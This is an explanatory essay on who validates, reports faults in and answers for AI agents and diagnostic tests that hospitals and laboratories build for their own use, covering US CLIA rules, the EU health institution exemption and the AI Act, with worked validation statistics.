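# Who answers for AI tools that an institution builds and uses itself

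## What changes when the builder is also the user

Many organisations now build AI systems for their own work. Hospitals write software that reads their patients' records, banks score their own loan applicants, public agencies sort their own case files, and AI companies run unreleased models on their own research, which policy writers call internal deployment. These are all in-house tools, meaning tests, devices or AI systems that an organisation makes and uses itself but does not sell. Most product safety law is written for products that are sold, so when the maker and the customer are one organisation, it is often unclear who should check that the tool works, who should tell others when it fails and who should pay if it harms someone. Most of the evidence on these questions comes from medicine, because hospitals and laboratories made their own tests and devices for decades before they made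 AI.

### One agent, built or bought

A hospital might build an AI agent to help discharge patients. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps and takes actions, such as placing an order or changing a record, while a simpler tool only returns an answer. The hospital buys access to a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and its staff write the rest: the instructions, the link to the electronic health record, and the limits on what the agent may access or change. Each morning the agent reads the notes, laboratory results and medication lists of patients who might leave, and proposes discharge orders. A doctor reads each proposal and signs or changes it.

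Duke University's health system has already built a tool similar to the imagined discharge agent. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes this tool, Scout, which is built on OpenAI's models. Scout searches one patient's record in several steps, answers questions with a link from every claim to its source, and drafts documents. Over 11 months, 2,635 people used it for 80,465 tasks. Unlike the imagined agent, Scout does not recommend treatment.

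In April 2026, clinicians at Duke testing a discharge-summary task noticed that the model sometimes misread doses written out in prose and added them up wrongly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. No wrong total reached a patient's chart. Duke's team told the model to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses, first in that task and later for every user.

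Now suppose the discharge agent has the same fault and a doctor signs a wrong dose.

Validation, which tests whether a tool does what it is meant to do on cases like those it will handle in use, should have caught this. If the hospital had bought the agent, the vendor would have had reason to test it before the sale, and the hospital's pharmacists could have tried it on old charts before anyone signed a contract. The pharmacists would have had no stake in the product and could have turned it down. An in-house agent has no such independent customer. The people who choose the test cases are often the people who wrote the instructions, and they tend to test the situations they thought of. External validation tests a tool on data, or at a site, that played no part in building it. Another hospital could do this with its own patients, but it has little reason to if it will never use the agent.

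Only people with deep knowledge of clinical documentation could see Duke's fault, and an in-house team has the advantage of working near such people. But this is a fault that Duke found. Yeh and colleagues could not compile a complete series of incidents, so nobody knows how many others were missed.

Building a tool in-house also changes how faults are reported. A pharmacist who finds a wrong dose in a vendor's output has little to lose by complaining, since the fault is someone else's, and the vendor can then warn its other customers. When the hospital built the agent, it learns of a fault that is its own. It may repair the agent within days and tell no one outside, while another hospital running the same model with similar instructions gets the same calculation errors.

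Building an agent in-house also affects who pays when it harms a patient. Product law generally applies to whoever sells or supplies a product, so a patient harmed by an agent the hospital bought may have a claim against the vendor as well as the hospital. The hospital can also shift some of the loss by contract. *Hospitals Are Fueling AI Innovation, Should They Own A Piece Of It?* (2026), from the law firm Sheppard Mullin, advises hospitals that work with AI developers to negotiate indemnities (promises to cover the other side's losses), warranties and an agreed division of liability. A hospital that built its own agent can negotiate only with the supplier of the language model, which sold a general-purpose product and never saw the instructions that produced the wrong dose, so the claim falls on the hospital and perhaps on the doctor who signed.

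In some jurisdictions, legal duties can begin when a product is used, even if it is never sold. EU law covers "putting into service", the first use of a product for its intended purpose, which can include use by its own maker. The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops an AI system or has it developed, from the deployer, who uses it. One organisation can be both. However, EU and UK rules on medical devices exempt hospitals from most duties for devices they make and use themselves, if they meet certain conditions.

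Buying a tool does not guarantee any of these checks either. In November 2026, Scale AI launched five hospital agents, including one for order guidance and one for reviewing records. *Scale AI Launches Five On-Premises Hospital AI Agents* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company evaluates their reliability with its own proprietary benchmarks. The vendor is therefore assessing its own work, as an institution does when it builds its own tools. A sale does add a buyer who can ask for more checks, though some buyers will not.

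### How much of the agent the hospital made

"Building" covers very different amounts of work, and the amount affects what the builder is able to test.

Training a model means setting its internal parameters from data. Many hospitals have trained small risk scores on their own records, but large models need far more data. Epic, the biggest American supplier of electronic health records, trained a model called Curiosity on a database covering more than 320 million patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Adapting a model means training somebody else's model a little further on local examples, such as a hospital's past discharge letters. Assembling an agent means giving an existing model instructions, search tools and permissions without changing the model itself.

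The discharge agent is assembled from separate parts, and so are the hospital agents that researchers have described most recently. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes Stanford's ChatEHR, which passes patient records to whichever of several commercial and open models suits the task. One such task is screening patients for transfer. Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan keeps patient data inside a closed network and cannot use a model hosted by an outside supplier. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) explains how the team put Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone may download, on a server inside that network and built ten components around it, including a document search and a sealed space for running code. The platform went live on September 14, 2026. It works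 from exported files for now, and a link to the patient record is planned.

Unlike an organisation that trains its own model, one that builds a tool on a supplier's model usually does not know what went into the model. It therefore cannot rule out that the training data contained the questions it uses as a test. The supplier may also replace the model, so Stanford's team reruns its tests for each automated task whenever that happens.

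A language model's supplier can miss faults in an agent built with that model. In May 2026, Duke's developers found that one of Scout's search components could, on rare occasions, fail partway through a task. Scout checked for evidence only once, after that component had finished, so it could in principle have written an answer with no evidence behind it. The developers moved the check to just before the final answer. Testing the language model alone could not have exposed this fault, because it lay in how the components were combined. Whoever validates an agent therefore has to test the complete system, and only the hospital has the complete system for an in-house agent.

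### What an accuracy figure means

Suppose the discharge agent also flags patients who should stay because of an unresolved problem, such as a missing test result. In this invented example, the hospital tests it on the records of 1,000 past patients, 50 of whom had such a problem.

| | Problem present | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent flags the patient | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Agent does not flag | 5 | 855 | 860 |
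| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real problems that the agent catches, which is 45 of 50, or 90 percent. *Specificity* is the share of problem-free patients it correctly leaves unflagged, which is 855 of 950, also 90 percent. A doctor looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the *positive predictive value*, and here it is 45 of 140, or 32 percent, so about two flags in three are false alarms. The *negative predictive value*, the chance that an unflagged patient has no problem, is 855 of 860, or 99.4 percent.

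Predictive value depends on how common the problem is. On a ward where 200 patients in 1,000 have the problem, the same agent with the same sensitivity and specificity produces 180 true flags and 80 false ones, and its positive predictive value rises to 69 percent. A hospital that validates the agent on one ward and deploys it on another can be badly wrong about how much to trust a flag, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

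Laboratory medicine also distinguishes between analytical validity, which is whether a test measures its target correctly, and clinical validity, which is whether that measurement is related to the patient's condition. The discharge agent might report every missing result correctly and still be of little use if those results have no bearing on whether a patient is fit to go home.

All these measures apply to a single judgement, but an agent makes a series of them. If a discharge takes ten steps, each step is right 99 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the agent completes all ten without error about 90 percent of the time. Accuracy on single steps is therefore little evidence of an agent's reliability until someone has also measured complete runs.

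### What a small test can prove

Hospitals often have few cases to test on. If the agent catches 20 problems out of 20, its measured sensitivity is 100 percent, but a weaker agent could get the same result by luck. An agent with a true sensitivity of *p* has a chance of *p* to the 20th power of catching all 20. A 95 percent confidence interval conventionally leaves 2.5 percent at each end, so its lower limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 2.5 percent. That value is about 83 percent, which means a perfect score on 20 cases is compatible with an agent that misses about one problem in six.

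Rare failures are even harder to rule out. If an agent completes 300 runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This estimate comes from the statistical rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of runs. At a 1 percent rate, 50,000 actions would produce about 500 failures, and Scout's users passed 50,000 tasks in less than a year. The hospital would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000.

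Real validations are often much smaller than 300 runs. In *EHR-MCP*, Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) connected OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to the record database at Keio University Hospital in Tokyo and tested it on six tasks with eight patients. Even a perfect score on eight patients would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 63 percent. At Duke, a saved instruction that a handful of colleagues want to share must succeed more than 85 percent of the time on at least five cases. If only five cases are tested, it must succeed on all five, and that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 48 percent. The next stage, for up to about 20 users, requires at least 30 runs, and 30 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above roughly 10 percent. Yeh and colleagues call these thresholds pragmatic and acknowledge that nobody has independently validated them. In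 Duke's favour, the requirements rise with the number of users, and Scout itself had already been tested in a randomised trial.

That trial included a manual review of 187 of Scout's claims, which found no fabrications. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 1.6 percent. At Stanford, Shah and colleagues estimated 0.73 hallucinations (statements with no support in the record) per summary. These results don't show that Duke's tool fabricates less often. If a Stanford summary held 50 separate claims, a number chosen only for illustration, 0.73 per summary would be about 1.5 percent of claims, a rate the Duke review cannot rule out for Scout.

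The arithmetic also makes most tests look stronger than they are, because it assumes independent cases that resemble the real work. Three hundred runs on the same ten charts are much closer to ten cases than to 300. Enda and colleagues in Hokkaido asked their system 180 questions about hospital documents, three times each, and it answered 97.2 percent correctly when it could search the documents itself. The development team wrote the questions, which is a sound way to compare two designs but a weaker guide to what happens when a resident asks something the developers didn't anticipate.

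### How common such agents are

Estimates of how many health organisations run agents differ widely, and most come from companies with something to sell. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for Imprivata, a digital security company. It found that 28 percent of organisations had agents in production and another 44 percent were piloting or testing them. It also found that 72 percent of respondents said staff were deploying AI tools or agents without formal IT approval, a result that favours Imprivata's business because it sells access controls. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed American health leaders, including those at insurers and technology firms, in the last quarter of 2025 and found that 19 percent had implemented agents and another 51 percent were running trials. *Assessing healthcare's agentic AI readiness*, from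 Microsoft, which also sells such tools, presents research with the Health Management Academy from January 2026. Its figure for care providers is far lower, with 3 percent using agents live and 43 percent piloting or testing them.

The surveys' estimates differ partly because they were taken at different times. *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025*, from Becker's Hospital Review, summarises a 2025 survey by the research firm KLAS in which one organisation reported using agents, out of more than 3,000 respondents. The surveys also questioned different people, and a security officer may count as an agent something that a chief executive would not. Trials seem to be common, and live use seems to have grown during 2026, but the level of live use could be anywhere from a few percent to a quarter.

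None of these figures separates agents a hospital built from agents it bought. The closest comparison comes from McKinsey, which found that 19 percent of leaders at care organisations were willing to build generative AI in-house, while 36 percent were considering off-the-shelf products. Working with an outside vendor remained the most common approach.

Until recently, a hospital needed a team like Duke's or Stanford's to build its own AI tools. Epic, which holds 43.7 percent of the American market for acute-care hospital records, is removing that barrier with Agent Factory, a drag-and-drop platform on which hospital staff can make agents without writing code. Phil Lindemann, an Epic vice president, told MedCity News (2026) that new tools sometimes go from concept to deployment in days or weeks. Epic plans a wide release in 2027, but early adopters are already using the platform. ECU Health,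 one of these early adopters, built an agent that summarises requests to transfer patients, which Epic estimates saves 20 hours a week. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reports that in October Epic added a way for these agents to carry out tasks in other companies' software.

Adam Farren, who runs the rival medical-records company Canvas Medical, praised Epic's approach but told MedCity News that hospitals were not ready for it and should first prove themselves with narrow agents that solve one problem. Farren competes with Epic, but his advice makes sense because a broad agent can fail in more ways, and a few weeks of development leave little time to test for them. Fierce Healthcare also quotes Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, inviting hospitals to make agents and share them with others. A hospital that does so becomes a supplier to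 other hospitals, though it may have tested its agent only enough for use in its own wards.

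## The case for professional self-oversight in laboratories

A laboratory-developed test is a diagnostic test that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses. A laboratory also creates one when it alters a commercial test that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed, even if it changes only how staff handle the sample. Sheldon Campbell, a Yale professor who directs laboratories for the veterans' health system in Connecticut, told Healthcare Dive that the term covers "any test that's not done exactly the way the FDA approved it".

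Many laboratory professionals believe that the trained people who make such a test should answer for it, under rules that govern the laboratory and its staff. The Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP), a society of about 2,900 doctors, scientists and technologists, made this case in an April 2024 letter to Senator Bill Cassidy, *Request for information from Stakeholders on Regulation of Clinical Tests*. The American Clinical Laboratory Association (ACLA), a trade association of leading laboratories, made it to him the same month in *Comments on the Diagnostics Reform Request for Information*. The FDA was then preparing to regulate these tests as medical devices, a plan that a federal court struck down in March 2025 after both groups sued.

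### Why professionals want to answer for their own tests

AMP regards a laboratory's own test as a medical service. Board-certified professionals in one laboratory design, validate and run the test, and interpret the result for the treating doctor. AMP says their involvement "greatly mitigates any risk to a patient or the public". They can also change the test quickly. If research links another gene to hereditary cancer, a laboratory can add that gene to its own panel, while the maker of a commercial kit would have to go back to the FDA.

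Rare diseases provide the most concrete evidence. Companies seldom develop tests that few patients will need, and ACLA names Rett syndrome, Fabry disease and Huntington's disease among the conditions for which only laboratory-developed tests existed in 2024. The FDA's exemption for rare conditions covers a diagnostic test only if no more than 8,000 Americans a year would undergo testing. A disease that affects 100 people might not qualify, because doctors might have to test more than 8,000 to find them. AMP also warned about cost, citing the FDA's analysis of its 2023 proposal, which put the one-time expense at $29.6 million per laboratory. The FDA later revised the proposal, so this figure does not describe the final rule.

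This is a good argument for exempting rare-disease tests, but a weaker one for exempting every test a laboratory makes. ACLA suggested an exemption based on how many people have a disease, and it had helped shape the VALID Act, a failed bill that would have required FDA review of high-risk tests. AMP wanted Congress to keep the FDA from regulating laboratories' own tests at all.

In an outbreak, laboratories can use their own tests before any commercial test exists. According to ACLA, there was no FDA-approved test for Ebola, Zika or Middle East respiratory syndrome when each first emerged, and laboratories' own tests let doctors treat and isolate patients sooner. The record from COVID-19 is less favourable. The FDA let certain laboratories start using their tests after notifying the agency but before it had authorised them. It later reported that some of these tests performed badly or had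 been poorly validated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Laboratory-Developed Tests (LDTs)* (2025). The agency also blamed the lower standard of evidence it had set for the emergency, so the laboratories were not solely responsible for the failures.

Professionals also argue that they know their patients. A hospital laboratory that serves a cancer centre tests samples from many people with weakened immune systems, and its staff can adapt a test to them and discuss a puzzling result with their doctors. But laboratories no longer serve only patients nearby, and local knowledge does not protect a patient whose sample comes from another state. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2021) found that some laboratory-developed tests reach millions of people, including genetic tests that consumers order by post without a prescription.

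### How much testing is involved

Pew estimates that American laboratories run about 3.3 billion diagnostic tests a year, but nobody knows how many of these are laboratory-developed because no registry lists them. The number of laboratories that develop their own tests is also disputed. In 2014 the FDA estimated 650, while ACLA said all 11,633 laboratories certified to develop such tests did so.

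*Laboratory-Developed Test Orders in an Academic Health System* (Rychert, Schmidt and Genzen, 2022) examined 3,016,928 test orders from 2021 at the University of Utah's health system. Of these, 116,583, or 3.9 percent, were for laboratory-developed tests. The share was 5.6 percent at the cancer centre and 3.6 percent at the main hospital. All three researchers had posts at ARUP Laboratories, which belongs to the university and makes such tests. If the same share held nationally, laboratories would run roughly 130 million of their own tests a year, but one academic system is a weak basis for a national estimate.

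There are many different laboratory-developed tests, even if they make up a small share of orders. The FDA's economic analysis of its 2024 rule, *Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule*, used an estimate of about 67 per affected laboratory, while outside commenters' figures ranged from 13 to 310. AMP reports that the FDA had assumed 1,200 affected laboratories, which would mean about 80,000 tests. AMP thought this far too low and cited a count of 175,000 genetic tests alone.

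These figures support the professionals' claim that reviewing every test would be an enormous job. The Utah data also suggest a way to reduce the work, because 167 tests accounted for 90 percent of the laboratory-developed orders. Reviewing only those tests would have left out fewer than 12,000 of the system's three million orders. However, some rarely ordered tests may be risky, so volume alone would be a poor way to choose which tests to review.

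### What a laboratory must do before using its own test

Clinical laboratories work under federal supervision. Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) in October 1988 to ensure accurate and reliable testing wherever laboratories examine human samples for medical purposes. The first detailed rules followed in February 1992, according to the Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022). The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, enforces the rules.

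A laboratory first needs a certificate. A new one can begin work on a registration certificate, which allows testing until inspectors have visited.

It must then measure how well each test performs before it reports any patient's result. The current requirements appear in the eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, part of the online code of federal regulations. For an unmodified commercial test, the laboratory confirms that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and the range of values the test can report, and checks that the manufacturer's normal values suit its own patients. For a test of its own, it has to establish all of these itself. It must also establish the test's analytical sensitivity, which is the smallest amount it can detect, and its analytical specificity, which includes whether other substances in the sample disturb the reading. (These differ from the diagnostic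 sensitivity and specificity described earlier.)

CLIA requires more work for an in-house test than for a bought one. But it sets no minimum number of samples and no passing score, so the laboratory decides how much evidence is enough.

The laboratory must also set up calibration and quality controls and write a procedure for staff to follow. Its director must approve, sign and date the procedure before anyone uses it. The professional argument depends on this named person. The eCFR's *Laboratory director responsibilities* requires the director to ensure that the chosen methods can give results good enough for patient care, and the director remains responsible for delegated duties. However, the director of a laboratory that does complex tests, which include all laboratory-developed tests, may run up to five laboratories and has to visit each only twice a year. Patients can therefore be sure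 that someone is answerable, but the rules don't guarantee that the director watches the work closely.

### What happens after the test goes into use

Laboratory staff must usually run control samples every day they test patients' samples. A test that measures an amount needs two controls at different concentrations, and a test that gives a yes-or-no answer needs one positive and one negative. If the controls fail, the laboratory cannot report patients' results. Where a test requires it, staff also recheck the calibration at least every six months and after events such as the replacement of a critical part. COLA (2025), which accredits laboratories, also tells them to validate any change to their own tests and re-establish every performance figure the change might affect.

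Proficiency testing adds an outside check. An approved programme sends the same samples to many laboratories and grades their results. Staff must test these samples just as they would test patients' samples. When a test measures an amount, the correct answer is often the average of the participants' results after the programme removes extreme values. Two failures in three consecutive rounds count as unsuccessful participation, for which CMS can impose sanctions.

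Federal rules require this outside grading only for listed substances and types of test. For anything else, the eCFR's *Evaluation of proficiency testing performance* requires the laboratory itself to verify accuracy at least twice a year. The Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, accepts several methods, including testing blind samples with known values, splitting patients' samples with another laboratory, and comparing results with another instrument or method. This last method could be carried out entirely in-house. AMP acknowledges that the federal rules do not specifically cover molecular pathology, its members' field, although private accreditors often demand more. The outside check is therefore weakest for some of the most complex tests laboratories make.

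CMS or its agents generally inspect a laboratory every two years, unless it has chosen a private accreditor that CMS approves. Under the eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements*, inspectors may copy any record they need, watch staff work and have them test samples. CMS can also inspect accredited laboratories and compare its findings with the accreditor's. A laboratory that breaks the rules can be fined or lose its certificate or Medicare payments, and anyone convicted of an intentional violation can go to prison.

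### What CLIA does not require

A laboratory does not have to prove clinical validity, because the performance figures listed in the rule all concern measurement. AACC, the clinical chemists' association, accepted this point in *Modernization of CLIA* (2021), though it wants CLIA to remain the main form of oversight. The director's general duty to choose methods good enough for patient care bears on clinical validity, but the rule does not specify what evidence would satisfy that duty.

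LabCorp, a large laboratory company, marketed OvaSure as a laboratory-developed test for ovarian cancer in women at high risk. Pew reports that only one in 15 positive results was correct, a positive predictive value of about 7 percent. A laboratory could measure everything in a blood sample accurately and still sell a test like this. The FDA sent a warning letter and the test left the market within months, but after the 2025 court ruling most, and perhaps all, laboratory-developed tests are outside the FDA's authority.

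No one outside the laboratory has to review a test before patients rely on it. The laboratory gathers the evidence, and its director signs the procedure. Inspectors may not look at that evidence for up to two years.

The law also does not require laboratories to report harm to a public database. AMP points out that a laboratory must tell whoever ordered a test about a wrong result, issue a correction and keep a record. Accreditors must also alert CMS within ten days if they find a problem that puts patients in immediate danger. These duties help the patient whose result was wrong, but they do not require anyone to tell other laboratories that a similar method has failed. CMS publishes an annual list of laboratories it has sanctioned for breaking rules, but the list does not count injured patients.

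Professional groups do not defend all of these gaps. AMP has proposed minimum standards for clinical validity, public summaries of validation data and error reports to CMS. In May 2026 Representative Neal Dunn introduced a bill with some similar aims. Covington's *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act (Enhancing CLIA Act) of 2026* (2026) describes it as the first on the subject since the court ruling. According to ADLM, as the clinical chemists' association is now called, Dunn's office says the bill would create a public database of test performance and a central system for reporting errors. Outside confirmation that a test is valid would be voluntary.

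Officials from both agencies have objected to building on CLIA. Shuren and Hughes (2024), in *FDA and CMS Statement*, wrote that CMS "does not have the expertise to assure that tests work". They were defending the FDA's planned rule, but CMS has little reason to understate its own competence, and AMP's plan relies on CMS. To address this, AMP would require special training for inspectors. Like AMP, Campbell prefers gradual improvement within CLIA to a second regulatory system.

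### Whether the argument carries over to a hospital's AI agent

CLIA does not cover the discharge agent imagined earlier. It defines a laboratory as a place that examines "materials derived from the human body", and the agent examines records. Software that a laboratory builds into one of its own tests, for instance to interpret a tissue image, would probably count as part of that test. CLIA could therefore require a hospital to measure the performance of its pathology software but not of an agent that proposes drug orders. Another law would have to require supports like CLIA's for the agent, or the hospital would have to choose to adopt them.

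The doctor who signs each discharge proposal is not a substitute for a laboratory director, because the doctor checks one patient's orders at a time and may never see that the agent makes the same mistake with many patients. A hospital could appoint someone to answer for the agent as a whole, but a medical qualification would not by itself equip that person to validate software. AMP's argument also depends on the people who build a test being trained in testing, and hospital staff who assemble an agent on a drag-and-drop platform may not be.

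Some of the laboratory's routine would transfer easily. Each morning, staff could give the agent two invented charts with known correct answers and stop it if it got either wrong. This check might reveal that a supplier had changed the underlying model overnight. Two charts would catch only gross faults, though, because an agent that handles them correctly can still fail on an unusual medication list. A blood test measures the same substance in every sample, while a discharge agent may take different steps for every patient.

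Outside grading would be harder to copy. An organiser could send the same fictional charts to many hospitals, but each would need a copy of its record system where the agent could place orders without affecting real patients. The charts would also have to stay secret, or they might end up in a model's training data. Grading against the average answer would be especially risky. If most hospitals had built their agents on the same language model, the agents could all make the same error, which would then match the average and look correct.

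Inspection every two years would also be too slow, because staff can build a tool in days and the supplier can replace its model at any time. COLA's rule on changes fits agents better, and Stanford already does something similar by rerunning its tests whenever a model changes. The rule would also have to cover edits to an agent's instructions, since Duke's team changed how its tool handled doses for every user by editing only the instructions.

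## The case for a conditional exemption for hospitals

EU law takes a position between trusting professionals to oversee themselves and treating every hospital as a device company. A hospital may make a device for its own patients without the outside review that most commercial devices need, if it meets certain conditions. This health institution exemption appears in Article 5(5) of both the EU's Medical Devices Regulation and its separate regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood. Unlike the American rules for laboratories, the exemption covers many kinds of software, so it could apply to the discharge agent imagined earlier.

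The first argument for the exemption is that some patients need devices that no company sells for them. A children's hospital, for example, may need a device that manufacturers sell only for adults. If the hospital had to go through the full commercial procedure for a device that only it would use, it might give up, and its patients would go without. The European Commission accepts this reasoning and calls in-house devices essential where products on the market cannot meet a patient group's needs. The same reasoning limits the exemption, because a hospital that could buy a suitable product has a much weaker case for avoiding review.

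The manufacturer of most commercial devices needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation authorised in the EU to assess products before they may be sold. The manufacturer also puts a CE mark on the product to declare that it meets EU law. An exempt hospital needs neither. It must still meet the general safety and performance requirements in Annex I of the regulation, but it judges for itself whether it has done so.

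Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants a middle course in the United States too. According to *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, he asked Congress for a specific framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use. He would neither regulate these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts told RAPS that they supported the plan.

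### Whether the agent qualifies

The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), made up of representatives of all the member states, explained the conditions in its *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023). The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. But the guidance is meant to get national authorities to apply the article in the same way, so a hospital would be unwise to ignore it.

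The exemption matters only for medical devices, and software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. An agent that proposes drug orders for a particular patient probably has such a purpose, while one that only formats finished discharge letters probably does not, and the hospital could run it without meeting any of the exemption's conditions. The hospital has some influence over whether its agent counts as a device, because the hospital itself states what the agent is for.

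Assembling an agent from bought parts can count as making a device. MDCG's description of manufacturing includes combining products into a new device, and its examples of in-house devices include software that a health institution develops for its staff to use on site. A hospital can also become a manufacturer without writing any software. If it buys a CE-marked tool made to summarise records and decides to use it to suggest doses, it has changed the tool's intended purpose, and Article 5(5) applies. Article 5(5) does not cover a doctor who does this alone, though national law may.

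### Staying within one legal entity

An exempt hospital may not transfer its device to another legal entity, so how widely an agent can be used depends partly on how a country organises its hospitals. Under MDCG's guidance, several hospitals in different places can form one legal entity if they share an organiser, a quality system and a healthcare strategy. One hospital building can also house several legal entities. The discharge agent could therefore run in all ten hospitals of a group that forms one entity, but not in a separately run clinic on the ground floor of one of them. The ten hospitals may have very different patients, and the ban on transfer does not ensure that the agent's flags are equally reliable in all of them.

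Staff may use in-house software remotely, but patients may not use it outside the institution. MDCG rules out applications in which patients at home enter medical data that professionals then use. If the hospital let discharged patients report their symptoms through the agent, the agent would lose the exemption.

The rules on what a hospital may share are less clear. MDCG does not count a written protocol as a device, even if it describes how to make one, so hospitals can exchange protocols freely. But an agent consists partly of written instructions to a language model. A hospital that sends another hospital a document explaining how it built its agent is probably sharing a protocol. The second hospital then makes its own device and must meet every condition itself. If the first hospital sends a package ready to run, it has probably transferred a device. MDCG's guidance dates from January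 2023 and does not discuss agents, so the exact line between the two is uncertain. European hospitals that accept Epic's invitation to share agents would have to work this out.

### A quality system that fits software

The hospital must make and use the device under an appropriate quality management system, the written procedures and responsibilities an organisation uses to control its work. MDCG suggests using the rules for commercial manufacturers as a guide. The system should make managers responsible for resources, control how staff make the device, manage risks throughout the device's life and let staff trace which patients a faulty device affected.

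A hospital cannot assume that its existing accreditation is enough. MDCG advises laboratories that complying with EN ISO 15189, the standard for medical laboratories, is not sufficient by itself, because the standard does not cover manufacturing devices. The same reasoning applies to a hospital that is accredited for patient care but has never developed software.

Risk management must include user errors. A doctor who has signed 40 good proposals in a row may sign the next one without reading it. The hospital has to treat this as a risk of the device, not just as carelessness by the doctor, and try to reduce it, for example by making the doctor confirm each changed dose separately.

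MDCG also advises hospitals to evaluate and document critical changes, but doesn't define "critical". This is a serious omission for agents, because their model, instructions and permissions can all change at any time. A cautious hospital would treat all such changes as critical until it had rerun its tests.

### The search for an equivalent product

The most distinctive condition is that the hospital must explain in its records why no equivalent device on the market can meet the specific needs of its patient group well enough. MDCG (2023) gives the example of oestradiol, a hormone. Commercial tests can measure it in healthy women, but women with breast cancer who take aromatase inhibitors need a more sensitive method. A laboratory that serves these women could justify making its own test.

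Before building its agent, the hospital has to look for equivalent CE-marked devices available in its own country. It can consult Eudamed, the European database of medical devices, as well as manufacturers and conferences. Scale AI's order-guidance agent, for instance, would count only if it had a CE mark and the hospital could obtain it. The hospital must keep checking the market while the agent is in use. If it finds a product that is at least as good and meets its patients' needs, it should begin switching to it.

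MDCG excludes devices that a hospital makes purely for financial reasons. This could disqualify many agents, since hospitals often build them to save staff time, as ECU Health did in the United States. A European hospital would need a clinical reason as well. It might show that the available products misread notes in its doctors' language, or that they have never been tested on the drug combinations its transplant patients take.

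A hospital would need a large test to show that its own agent performs better than a commercial one. Suppose the commercial agent catches 90 percent of unresolved problems and the hospital's agent catches 95 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the hospital would have to test each agent on about 430 patients who had such a problem. If 50 patients in 1,000 have one, that means about 8,600 records for each agent. Running both agents on the same records would reduce the work, but the test would still be far larger than the hospital validations described earlier.

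This condition limits how many devices are exempt from outside review, but meeting it is not evidence that a device works. A hospital could meet it with a poor agent if nobody sold a suitable one.

### What the hospital must write down and publish

The hospital must keep documentation of where and how it made each in-house medical device, how the design works, what the device is for and how well it performs. The documentation must be detailed enough for the national authority to check that the device meets the safety requirements. For diagnostics, this duty covers only class D, the highest-risk class, unless national law extends it.

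MDCG's suggested contents for the file include raw materials and the control of suppliers. An agent's closest equivalent to a raw material is its language model. The hospital can record the model's name and version, but usually not what went into its training. It can therefore document how the complete agent performed in tests, but may not be able to explain why the agent failed one.

The authority can ask to see the design, the safety data and the justification for not buying a product. Once the device is in routine use, the authority can also ask about performance, complaints and repairs. The hospital must answer, but under Article 5(5) it does not need anyone's approval before it starts. Some countries may require the hospital to notify the authority. Elsewhere, the authority may not know that the agent exists.

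A public declaration partly solves this problem. The hospital must publish its name and address, identify each device and declare that the device meets the safety requirements, or explain which ones it does not fully meet. MDCG's model form also has columns for risk class and intended purpose, but none for accuracy or known errors. A patient could therefore learn that the hospital made the agent but not how often it proposes a wrong dose. A complete set of European declarations would still help regulators find devices made by hospitals, whereas no registry lists the tests that American laboratories develop themselves.

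The hospital must also review its experience with the device and correct any faults. MDCG recommends a written procedure for collecting performance data and handling incidents, but national law determines whether the hospital has to report an incident to anyone outside.

Finally, the exemption does not cover manufacture on an industrial scale. Neither regulation defines "industrial scale", and MDCG tells authorities to weigh the volume of production, the commercial aspects and the manufacturing process in each case. These factors suit objects better than software, since a hospital can make one copy of an agent and use it 80,000 times. MDCG accepts that analysing a large number of samples does not automatically make a laboratory's test industrial, and a hospital could argue that the same applies to an agent that processes a large number of patient records.

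### Why the AI Act may not apply

The EU's AI Act puts its most demanding duties on "high-risk" systems. In joint guidance with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board, MDCG (2025) explains when medical AI counts as high-risk under Article 6(1) of the Act. The AI must be a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device must require assessment by a notified body. The guidance includes a table that applies this test to each type of device. It lists in-house devices under Article 5(5) as not requiring a notified body, and so not high-risk.

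The discharge agent's legal status therefore depends on who made it. EU law sorts medical devices into classes from I to III by risk. If a company sold the agent as a device in class IIa or above, a notified body would have to assess it and the AI Act would classify it as high-risk. If the hospital built the same agent for itself under the exemption, it would not need that assessment or be classified as high-risk, even though a wrong dose would be just as dangerous.

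An exempt hospital must still follow the device regulations, but it may skip duties in the AI Act that seem well suited to an agent. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, which would help investigators find the step at which a discharge went wrong. Their makers must also meet rules on data quality and human oversight. MDCG and the AI Board acknowledge that the device regulations "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems" and say the AI Act complements them by addressing those risks.

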